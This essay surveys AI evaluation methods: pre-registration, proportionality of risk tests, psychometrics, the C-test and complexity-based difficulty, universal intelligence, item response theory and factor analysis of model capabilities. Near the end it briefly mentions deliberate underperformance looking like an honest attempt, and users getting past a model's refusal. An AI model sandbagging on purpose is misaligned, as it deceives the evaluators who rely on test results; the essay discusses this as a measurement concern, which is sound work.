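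Item-level results also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on the same 500 items. From the averages alone, the gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The item-level results might show that the models differ on only 14 items, of which the higher-scoring model got 12 right and the other got 2. The standard error is then about 0.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

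Current practice falls far short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations, the records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The study's databases rely partly on automatic extraction, so some of the missing settings may be in documents the software did not capture. The study draws on Every Eval Ever, a shared repository that accepts item-level results in a common format.

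Publishing test questions makes contamination more likely. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the questions private and releasing each result with a description of what the question requires, but then outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes.

### Registering the plan

Even complete results can mislead if the developer chose which tests to report. Suppose a new version of a model is no better than the old one, and the developer runs both on 20 benchmarks. The new version will score higher on about ten of them by chance, and an announcement that lists only those ten will make it look better than the old one.

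Medicine and psychology deal with this through pre-registration. Researchers deposit their plan in a time-stamped archive before collecting data, so that readers can compare the plan with the final report. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol co-written by Hernández-Orallo, adapt the idea to AI. An evaluation goes through six phases:

1. Set the goals, separating the purpose of the project from what it will measure.
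2. Choose and justify the tests and the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and register it, publicly or privately.
4. Collect the data, beginning with a pilot.
5. Analyse the data as planned, along with anything unexpected.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan and file the final report.

The protocol covers the whole evaluation plan, which can include registered predictions. Evaluators can change the plan if they disclose and explain the changes. Carro and colleagues think the extra paperwork is worthwhile when the results will serve as evidence, for example in an audit. They advise against using the protocol for very urgent tests, purely exploratory work and well-established routine checks.

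The evidence that the protocol works is still indirect. Carro and colleagues applied it to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, which shows that it fits varied evaluations but not that it makes them more accurate. A dishonest evaluator could also run the tests first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues hope that reviewers who demand changes to the plan will discourage this.

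*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) has a neater solution, which is to preregister tests of unreleased models. After trying their protocol on 14 existing models, the researchers registered it on 25 March 2026 and committed to applying it to future models from four companies. Six eligible models followed. Since none of them existed at registration, nobody could have looked at their results in advance. But *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that registration does not guarantee construct validity, so a badly chosen test can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure.

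### How much testing is enough

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate to their aims. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) applies this principle to the choice of tests. It proposes a three-step check that weighs an evaluation against its burden on the provider, including computing, development work and disruption, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, an announcement by Irregular, a company whose chief executive is a co-author.

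Under the usual proportionality test in EU law, the evaluation must first be suitable, meaning that it provides meaningful information about the risk. It must also impose no more burden than an equally effective alternative would, and that burden must not be excessive for the aim. A benchmark that reveals nothing about the risk is therefore disproportionate even if it imposes little burden.

The European Commission (2026) describes a figure in the article in which each curve represents a type of evaluation and each point on it a particular version, such as one with more samples. An example shows why the choice of type and version matters. If a model fails a dangerous task in 100 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3%. After 1,000 failures, the limit falls to about 0.3%, at ten times the cost. But if the testers used a poor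 prompt throughout, the extra 900 attempts don't show what a better prompt would achieve, and the money would have been better spent on finding one.

### Psychometrics for machines

Psychologists have long used tests to try to explain and predict people's behaviour. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, proposes applying psychologists' methods to AI. The paper, later published in *Communications of the ACM*, centres on constructs, such as capabilities and personality traits, which nobody can observe directly but which are supposed to explain a range of behaviour.

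The argument starts from an assumption common in the study of human behaviour, that a fairly small number of constructs can account for a great variety of outputs. If so, evaluators can identify the constructs, write items that depend on them and check that the measurements are consistent and predictive. For example, a measure of spatial reasoning should help predict whether a system can find its way in a new place, recognise a rotated shape and draw up plans for an engine.

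Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, in which three constructs (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained much of the variation between models. This supports the assumption, but a different collection of models might produce different constructs. They also write that good results on constructs such as communication and clinical reasoning would allow confident predictions about a medical assistant, even in kinds of medicine that don't exist yet, but this goes too far, and the predictions would have to be tested.

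Sühr and colleagues object to giving machines tests made for people. Psychologists choose and calibrate the items using a human sample, such as English-speaking adults, and nothing guarantees that the scores mean the same for a language model. They write the answer to item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ says how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. A comparison between groups is valid only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that members of a group g with a given level of the trait have the same distribution of answers as everyone else with that level:

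F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Researchers can estimate αᵢ and λᵢ separately for people and for models. If the estimates differ significantly, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups.

Personality tests show how easily a score can mislead. Many contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", rated from 1 to 5, and the scorer reverses the second rating by subtracting it from 6. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 and 2, which average 3, and any other constant answer gives the same average. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that ignores the questions can appear to have a normal human personality.

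Wang and colleagues had already accepted much of this. They warn that reversing the order of questions can substantially change a language model's answers, and that quick responses, a sign of intelligence in people, may only mean that a model is small. They expect evaluators to need new tests for constructs found in AI systems, whether or not those constructs resemble human ones. Sühr and colleagues also want tests built specifically for AI. Both groups therefore reject simply applying human tests to AI, but would still use psychometric methods to build and check new tests.

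Whether people and machines can share a scale remains an open question. The *ADELE technical blog*, from the team behind the scales published in *Nature*, proposes defining a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance, on the premise that these may appear to some degree in humans, other animals and machines. Evaluators who rate items by the capabilities they require don't need a human sample to calibrate them, which answers part of the objection to a shared scale. But two systems may still reach the same answer in different ways. If one model works out a proof and another remembers it, the item measures reasoning only in the first, and invariance fails even between machines. Fresh items would expose the difference, because the model that relied on memory would do worse than its supposed level of reasoning predicts.

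## Difficulty defined by computation: the C-test and universal intelligence tests

To measure how difficult a task a system can handle, evaluators need to know how difficult each task is. If they measure difficulty by counting how many systems fail a task, the result depends on which systems they test, and all unsolved tasks are rated equally hard. More refined statistical methods also estimate difficulty from a group of systems, and they can't estimate it well until someone solves the task. Hernández-Orallo wanted a definition that depends only on the task, and he found one in algorithmic information theory.

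### Program length and running time

A very short program can produce the string 1010101010101010, because it only has to print "10" eight times. For a record of sixteen coin tosses, there is probably no shorter program than one that contains the whole record. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, write it as

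K_U(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

where p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits (binary digits), and U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs it.

Nobody can compute K in general. To be sure of having the shortest program, one would have to run all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop, with no general way to tell which. K also ignores effort, so a tiny program that needs a billion years makes its output "simple". The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a variant, Kt, that adds the logarithm of the running time:

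Kt_U(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ time(U, p, x) : U(p) = x }

Time here means computing steps, so a faster computer makes no difference. Suppose one program for x has 20 bits and takes 1,024 steps, and another has 25 bits and takes 8 steps. The first has a total of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 and the second has a total of 25 + log₂ 8 = 28, so the second is better by Levin's measure although it is longer. Kt is computable because a searcher who has a program with a total of 28 can abandon any other program as soon as its total reaches 28.

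Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains in *Artificiality's First Exam* why this sum is a natural measure of difficulty. Levin also described a universal search, which tries all programs and gives the shorter ones more time. It finds program p within about 2^l(p) × time(p) steps, a number whose base-2 logarithm is l(p) + log₂ time(p). A solver that starts with no knowledge and tries everything therefore needs about twice as many steps for an item whose Kt is one bit higher.

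### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built an intelligence test on these ideas in 1998, and he developed it further in "Beyond the Turing Test" (2000). They named it the C-test, for comprehension. The items look like the letter series in IQ tests, and the task is to supply the next letter. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reprint three of them:

| Kt | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
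| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The first series moves up three letters at a time. The second alternates two series. The odd-numbered letters are a, z, y, x, which run backwards through the alphabet and wrap around from a to z. The letters in between are a, c, e, which move up by two, so the next letter is g. The third series is easier to see in groups of four, such as b d b c and c e c d. Each group is the previous one moved up by a letter, and the c a b at the start is the end of an earlier group, a c a b. The next group begins with d.

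Programs in a very small programming language generate the C-test's series. A search through the possible programs then finds, for each series, the program that produces it with the lowest sum of program length and the logarithm of running time. That sum is the item's difficulty, and calculating it uses no human results.

A finite series can continue in any way if its rule can be complicated enough, so the test needs a criterion for the right answer. Hernández-Orallo requires that a series be "unquestionable", meaning that no rule of similar complexity fits the visible letters but predicts a different continuation. His example of a series that fails is a, b, b, c, c. "Write the nth letter n times" predicts another c, while "write a once and every later letter twice" predicts d, and the two rules are about equally simple. One more letter would rule out at least one of them. The rule must also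 explain every visible letter, without treating any as an exception.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) adds that people's performance on each exercise was related to its calculated difficulty, though it calls these results preliminary. If they hold up, a formula that uses no data about people can partly predict which puzzles people find hard. In their 2007 survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote that they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test.

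### A small program that passed IQ tests

Hernández-Orallo had planned to give the C-test to machines as well, but a student project at Monash University in Australia cast doubt on what the scores would mean. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96.27 on 12 IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did best on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern recognition and worst on those that required language and general knowledge.

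The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question and then tried a few stock rules, such as adding a fixed number each time. Its average score somewhat overstates its ability, because Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions in a form the program could read. They also credited it with 1/n of a point, the expected result of guessing, when they could not enter a question with n answer options, such as one with pictures. They had not yet programmed most of the question types they discuss. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recall that the program exploited the fact that most IQ questions come in a few formats.

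The C-test has only one format, so it should be even easier to prepare for. Sanghi and Dowe did not try their program on it, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept the lesson and conclude that the C-test perhaps covers only part of intelligence. The definition of Kt helps explain the problem, because it estimates the work for a solver that starts from nothing. A programmer who knows what the items look like can build in the common rules, so that the program searches only among those. The items may still be in the right order of difficulty, but a high score is no longer good evidence of ability at anything else.

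### Universal intelligence

In a C-test, the subject looks at a series and answers, and nothing it does affects what it sees next. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that also covers acting and planning. In their setting, an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, receives an observation and a reward from its environment at each step and chooses an action. For example, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imagine a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana if it presses the matching button.

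Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

- The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program can describe, provided that no agent can expect a total reward above 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^−K(μ) is a weight that halves with every extra bit.

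This is a weighted sum, like Burden's formula for a benchmark score, but the weights come from Occam's razor instead of a test builder's choices. Occam's razor is the general principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if one accepts the principle, the score covers only one fixed mix of tasks.

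Nobody can administer this definition as a test, because it includes infinitely many environments, most of which never end, and K is not computable. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and suggest Kt as one possible replacement for K, citing the C-test as evidence that it can work. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

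Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also criticize the weights. The roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less receive about 95% of the total weight, so an agent that is brilliant at complex tasks but careless at simple ones would get a poor score. They also argue that an environment with a long description may be easy in practice. For example, an environment could offer two actions at every step and be trivial except for a complicated section that only one sequence of n actions opens. An agent that acts at random will reach that section only once in 2ⁿ attempts on average, and the rest of the time it will find the environment very simple.

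### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to turn the definition into a test for any person, animal or machine, however fast or intelligent. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate. The estimate improves the longer the test lasts.

The first change makes complexity computable. Their version of Kt for environments adds the length of the program to the logarithm of its longest response time over the first n interactions:

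Kt_max(μ, n) = min { l(p) + log (longest response time in n interactions) }

A program that takes hours to respond counts as complex, so the test will rarely select it. The test also uses a finite number of environments, with a finite number of interactions in each. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe exclude environments in which the agent can get stuck where its actions no longer affect its rewards, because such environments don't measure how well it chooses.

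Hernández-Orallo and Dowe make a larger change to rewards, letting them range from −1 to 1 and accepting only balanced environments, in which a random agent's expected total is 0. If rewards were never negative, even a random agent's score would grow with the length of the test. Averaging over the interactions wouldn't help under Legg and Hutter's rule that the total is at most 1, because every agent's average would approach zero as the number of interactions grew.

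They give an example with three cells and three buttons. One cell contains a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the white ball's button earns +1, the black ball's −1 and the empty cell's 0. The display switches at random between four arrangements, two of which have the white ball in the first cell. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, while robots that always press the second or third average −1/4 each. A robot that presses at random averages 0, so the environment is balanced, and any score above 0 is better than chance.

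The last change is that the anytime test adapts the complexity of its environments to the subject's level as it runs, much as some computerised exams choose harder or easier questions depending on the answers so far. Simple environments don't tell strong agents apart, and a weak agent would waste most of the session on complex ones, which take a long time to learn. Because the test adapts, it doesn't have to rely on Legg and Hutter's weights to decide how much simple and complex environments should count.

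### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested a simplified prototype, without the adaptive part, on Q-learning and on 20 people from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation and updates it as rewards come in.

Each test had seven environments, with 3 to 9 connected cells. The subject moved from cell to cell, and so did two figures called Good and Evil, which repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, but the subject did not know at first which was which. A test allowed 350 steps in total, from 20 in the smallest environment to 80 in the largest, and took a person roughly 20 minutes. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull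 for Evil would have given them a hint that the Q-learning program didn't have. Each person took a different test, and the program took all 20.

| | Average reward | Standard deviation | Correlation of reward with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.257 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.444 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did better than chance, and both tended to get lower rewards when the movements of Good and Evil were more complex. This gives the theory some support, even though Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used a crude estimate of complexity, the length of the pattern after file compression.

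Yet Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the similar scores as a sign that something was wrong with the test. Q-learning cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, and they did not consider it very intelligent. With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but a test of general intelligence should have shown a large one. The program did have some advantages. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for it beforehand, and unlike the program, people couldn't forget one exercise before starting the next. Still, they thought the main fault was the mix of environments, which gave most of its weight to very simple patterns and allowed no rich interaction. They wanted more environments in which an agent has to build on what it already knows, respond to events and deal with others.

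This conclusion relies on a prior belief about who is more intelligent. Checking a test against such beliefs is a reasonable way to assess its construct validity, but it weakens the claim that a formula alone can define intelligence. One could also keep the test but stop calling it an intelligence test, since it may be a fair measure of how quickly a subject finds and exploits a repeating pattern.

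The experiment showed that people and programs can take the same test, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed the name "universal psychometrics" for a discipline that would measure humans, other animals and machines with such tests. These tests have to separate ability from the means of expressing it. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who could not speak and would have been at a severe disadvantage on a conventional IQ test. Examiners face the same problem when they test an animal or a program, and have to adapt how the subject perceives the task and responds to it without changing the task itself.

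### The choice of reference machine

K and Kt depend on the reference machine U. A programming language with a built-in command for the digits of π can produce them with a very short program, while another language may need a long one. For any two universal machines, which can run any program, the values of K for a string differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This constant matters little for very long strings, but it can easily be many times larger than the Kt of a short letter series, such as 9 or 14. For Kt, the bound also requires that the machines can imitate each other without losing much time, as Legg and Hutter point out in their survey.

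The choice of machine is a worse problem for universal intelligence, because it also determines each environment's weight. Suppose that on some machine the simplest environment, with a complexity of one bit, rewards agents that always press the left button. That environment has a weight of 1/2, so a device that only presses left would outscore many agents that do well almost everywhere else. Jan Leike and Hutter, who had co-written the definition, showed in 2015 that this defect is general and that the measure is entirely relative to the choice of machine. The difficulty of a C-test item can in principle also change with the machine, but Hernández-Orallo requires the simplest rule to be simpler than any alternative by a clear margin, which makes the correct answer less likely to change.

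In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo kept the idea that difficulty can come from computation, but applied it to a task's solution instead of its description. A maze with thousands of randomly coloured walls takes a long program to describe, yet a simple rule such as "keep a hand on the left wall" may be enough to get out. He also dropped the practice of weighting all tasks by their simplicity and adding up the results. An evaluator can instead report how often a subject succeeds at each level of difficulty, so readers can see where it begins to fail.

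### Language models as reference machines

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a new version, C-test ONE, which uses a language model as the reference machine. Programs are now descriptions in plain English. A language model assigns a probability to every next word or piece of a word (a token), and a token with probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so an expected one is cheap and a surprising one expensive. Difficulty is the lowest possible value of

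(cost of the hint, given the visible series) + log₂ (number of tokens used)

where the hint must lead the model to the right continuation. For 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 the model needs no hint, and only the second part remains. For H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, a hint such as "chemical elements" may be enough, since these are the first letters of the elements' symbols. On the tiny machine of the old test, such a series would have been extremely complex, because that machine knew no chemistry.

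A larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents the rules and writes out the series. The software discards series that don't come out the same way repeatedly, and shows more terms until no rival rule of similar complexity gives a different continuation. Finally, a small reference model has to continue the series with the help of a hint. It doesn't need to discover the rule, so items can pass this check even if much stronger models fail them. Of 151 items, 107 came out consistently. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 71 of these had an unquestionable continuation and 51 passed the final check.

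Twelve models then took the test without hints. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 across all models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The logarithm of the running time added little, since the hint part of the difficulty measure alone gave −0.78. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is one half. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, ability correlated with the index at 0.76.

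The measured level still depends on the choice of machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models by this measure, was expected to solve two thirds of the items at 129 bits when Qwen3-14B was the machine, at 194 bits with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and at 125 bits with Phi-4, a model from another family. This is partly because each machine certified a different set of items, but a level in bits means little without the name of the machine. The ranking of the models changed much less.

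With Qwen3-14B, Sol's fitted success rate is below one third from 190 bits upward, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo sees this range as room for measuring future systems, though he says it contains few items. A robust evaluation needs a scale that extends beyond what current systems can do, as this one does. But nobody can yet check whether an item at 380 bits is much harder than one at 250, because that would require systems that can solve some such items.

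All the items are in English, rely heavily on Western culture and are sequences made from a known rule. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step. Most everyday tasks, such as reviewing a contract or repairing a program, do not come with a known rule, so their difficulty still has to be determined another way.

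## Capability as distinct from performance

A system's performance is its result on a particular set of items. A capability is a property of the system that evaluators infer from such results, and it should stay the same when they switch to other items. Burden explains the difference with mazes. An evaluator measuring performance reports the share of the test mazes that a system solved. An evaluator measuring capability might report the largest maze size that the system can reliably solve, and adding more small mazes to the test should not change that size.

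Nobody can observe a capability directly, so evaluators might invent one and then treat it as real. Burden answers that scientists infer many useful things, such as gravity, from their effects. He accepts an inferred property if people agree on what it means and if it passes validity checks, most importantly whether it predicts results on other tests.

### From tasks to abilities

*Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) contrasts the usual task-oriented evaluation with ability-oriented evaluation ("ability" is his word for capability). An earlier version, *AI Evaluation* (2014), sets out the argument at length.

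Hernández-Orallo argues that specialised systems need only task-oriented evaluation, because they are only meant to perform well on one known task. Such performance reveals little about a system's intelligence, because the people who built it may have done much of the thinking. In his view, the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, with the help of a powerful machine. Even a system that does several tasks may be a collection of specialised programs. A robot could recognise a chessboard or a bridge table and start the matching program, but this would not help it with a third game.

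Nobody knows in advance which tasks assistants and household robots will have to do, so evaluators have to look for abilities such as reasoning or learning from examples. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but may not be sufficient. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability but also much else, so a failed driving test doesn't show which ability was missing.

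Hernández-Orallo admits that evaluating abilities was still at a very early stage. Evaluators have to define an ability and then find items that require it, whereas a task comes with a definition of success. His later contribution to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* discusses a list of 14 abilities that could apply to both people and AI.

### Characteristic curves

To estimate a capability from test results, an evaluator can sort the items by difficulty and calculate the success rate at each level. Plotting these rates against difficulty gives the system's characteristic curve, which usually starts high and falls as the items get harder.

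Suppose a system takes two tests of 100 sums each. Test A has mostly short numbers and test B mostly long ones.

| Length of the numbers | Correct in test A | Correct in test B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 53 of 60 | 9 of 10 |
| 20 digits | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| 30 digits | 1 of 10 | 7 of 60 |
| Score | 69% | 31% |

The scores are far apart, but the success rates at each length are nearly the same on both tests, at roughly 90%, 50% and 10%. If capability means the length at which the system succeeds half the time, it is 20 digits on both tests.

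In *I.G.* (2018), a collection of research notes, Hernández-Orallo defines capability as the area under the characteristic curve. If a system solved every sum of up to 20 digits and none longer, its curve would form a rectangle of height 1 and width 20, so its area would be 20 digits. A curve that slopes down evenly on both sides of 20 digits has almost the same area. An evaluator can also calculate the area when a bumpy curve crosses the halfway mark several times. But the area depends on the units of difficulty, so using the logarithm of the length instead would change the areas and perhaps the order of systems.

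The two tests agree only if the measure of difficulty captures what makes the items hard for the system. GPT-5 adds numbers better when their number of digits is a multiple of three, so a test with many 21-digit sums would make it look more capable than one with many 20-digit sums. An evaluator who compared only lengths might not notice the cause.

### Item response theory

In the addition example, the evaluator knew the difficulty of each item in advance. Item response theory (IRT) estimates difficulty and capability together, from a table of which test-takers got which items right. In its logistic model, the probability of a correct answer is

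P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the capability of the test-taker.
- b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale as θ.
- a is the item's discrimination, which determines how steeply success rises with capability.
- c is the guessing parameter, the chance that a test-taker with very low capability gets the item right anyway.

Software adjusts these values to make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers as probable as possible. For the addition example, θ = 20, a = 0.2 and c = 0 fit well, giving success rates of 88%, 50% and 12%. The formula also gives predictions for untested lengths, such as 27% at 25 digits. Near 20 digits, each extra digit lowers the chance of success by about five percentage points. If the sums had four answer options and the system guessed at random when it didn't know, c would be 0.25, and its chance of success at 20 digits would be 62.5%.

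Testers can save effort by choosing items near a system's level, as in the anytime test. In an example from the lecture slides, Hernández-Orallo (2014) treats the results below difficulty 5 and above difficulty 15 as known and concentrates testing in between. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* uses the results of 591 language models to cut three popular benchmarks to about 60 questions each, and argues that tests of this length can be reliable and valid.

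IRT can deal with a change in the mix of items, but its capability and difficulty values are relative to the test-takers. Only the difference θ − b matters in the formula, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, and they often use the average test-taker. A system with a capability of 1 is then above average in its group, but the same system could get −1 in a stronger group. Chess ratings are relative in a similar way, because they come from games against particular opponents.

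Analysts can reduce this problem by giving some of the same items to both groups and using them to line up the two scales. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which applies a similar model to whole benchmarks, relies on such overlaps. The method works only if the shared items are equally hard for both groups relative to the other items. Contamination can break this condition, because an item becomes easier for a group that has memorised it.

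### Items that better systems fail more often

In 2019, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied IRT to machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They treated each classifier as a test-taker and each case as an item. An item can have a negative discrimination, meaning that better classifiers fail it more often. With a discrimination of −0.2 and no guessing, a classifier whose ability is 10 points above the item's difficulty would have a 12% chance of success, while one 10 points below would have an 88% chance.

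One possible cause of negative discrimination is a wrong label. Suppose the zoologist who labels the nature reserve's pictures mistakes a fox for a dog. Classifiers that can recognise foxes will answer "fox" and get no credit, while a poor one may answer "dog" and be marked right. The average score doesn't show which picture is mislabelled, but negative discrimination helps to identify it. Someone should still look at an item before deleting it, because sound items can also have negative discrimination. For example, models that have learned more of what people write might be more likely to repeat a popular misconception, and removing a question about it would hide a real weakness.

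### Factor analysis: how many capabilities?

The logistic model gives each system a single capability. To find out whether one is enough, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between tasks across a group of systems. A task's loading on a factor measures how strongly its results depend on that factor. If two tasks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and nothing else in common, their results should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

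*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which Hernández-Orallo co-authored, is the analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks that Wang and colleagues cite. It used results from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance between models.

| Factor | Typical tasks | Correlation with model size (log) | Correlation with instruction tuning |
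|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Answering questions about a text, summarising | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | Predicting the next word | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | School mathematics, abstract patterns | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so a single score would have hidden a possible trade-off. The correlation between instruction tuning and comprehension was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

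The sample was small for this method, and the factor model fitted the data rather poorly. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and again found three factors with broadly the same tasks in each. But 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and many of these were different sizes or versions of one design, so the models were not independent cases. Naming the factors also involved judgement. Two tests of deductive reasoning had only weak loadings on the "reasoning" factor, while a test of social bias had one of the strongest.

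People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, g. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) expected language models' scores to correlate positively too, and found evidence that they do. They also ask whether the correlation reflects general intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned. Models trained on more and better text could improve on many tests together without sharing any one ability that people would call intelligence.

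*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a larger and more recent analysis, found that one factor was enough to summarize the results of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

The change from three factors to one doesn't necessarily mean that language models now work differently inside. Factor analysis describes how the systems in a group differ from each other, and Hernández-Orallo notes that g may be stronger or weaker with other people or other tasks. In the 2023 sample, 8 of the 29 models had instruction tuning, which probably helped to separate reasoning from language modelling. If every model in a sample is instruction-tuned, that difference disappears, and both abilities may simply improve with size. The tasks also changed. Burnell and colleagues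 included four tests of language modelling, while the later study's ten benchmarks are widely used measures of "intelligence" and practical abilities. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the tasks.

A single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in benchmark scores leaves 25% unexplained, which corresponds to a typical error of half the original spread (√0.25 = 0.5). If the scores on a benchmark typically lie 10 points from the average, predictions based on each model's exact position on the factor would still typically be off by about 5 points. That may be good enough for a rough ranking, but often not for choosing between two good models.

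It is also not entirely clear what the single factor measures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* takes the strong correlations as a sign that many current benchmarks test much the same thing, and offers tests of more basic abilities as a remedy. Kearns argues that such a factor may mostly be a stand-in for model size. His model, which treats size separately, described the data more simply than standard factor models. Research from 2026 therefore supports a strong general tendency among models but does not establish that each model contains one general capability.

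### What it means to say that a model can do something

A model may fail at a task with one prompt and succeed with another. Whether it "can" do the task then depends on what the word means. In a traditional philosophical analysis, being able to do something means that you would succeed if you tried. Applying this to a language model requires an account of trying that doesn't assume the model has intentions. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer one, which Burden's view of capabilities broadly follows. In Burden's summary, a model has a capability if it succeeds at a task when its output is best described as directed at that task.

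A model that responds to 127 × 82 with a poem about numbers hasn't attempted the sum, so its response is not evidence that it can't multiply. GPT-5.2's wrong answer of 10,314 was an attempt, so it does count as evidence. A refusal, like the poem, is not an attempt. Deliberate underperformance is harder to classify, because an intentionally wrong answer can look just like an honest attempt.

In a well-known objection to the traditional analysis, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines someone who would take a red sweet if he chose to, but whose morbid fear of red sweets prevents him from ever choosing one. The analysis implies that he can take the sweet, though most people would say he can't. A model that refuses every question about explosives is similar. An ordinary user who can't get instructions from it may say it can't give them, while a safety evaluator, who has to consider what happens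 if somebody gets past the refusal, may say it can. Both can be right if they state the conditions they have in mind.

A lucky success isn't enough for a capability either. *Just aware enough* (2026) calls an ability "generic" if it isn't tied to a particular moment, such as being able to draw a house in general rather than right now. Evaluators mostly want to know about generic abilities, so they need to see success in varied circumstances. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a model's average result, over a range of questions and prompts, to stay well above a baseline and to hold up under small changes in wording. This rules out luck and dependence on one particular phrase. But the average still depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, so it remains a measure of performance unless the evaluator also specifies how difficult the questions are.

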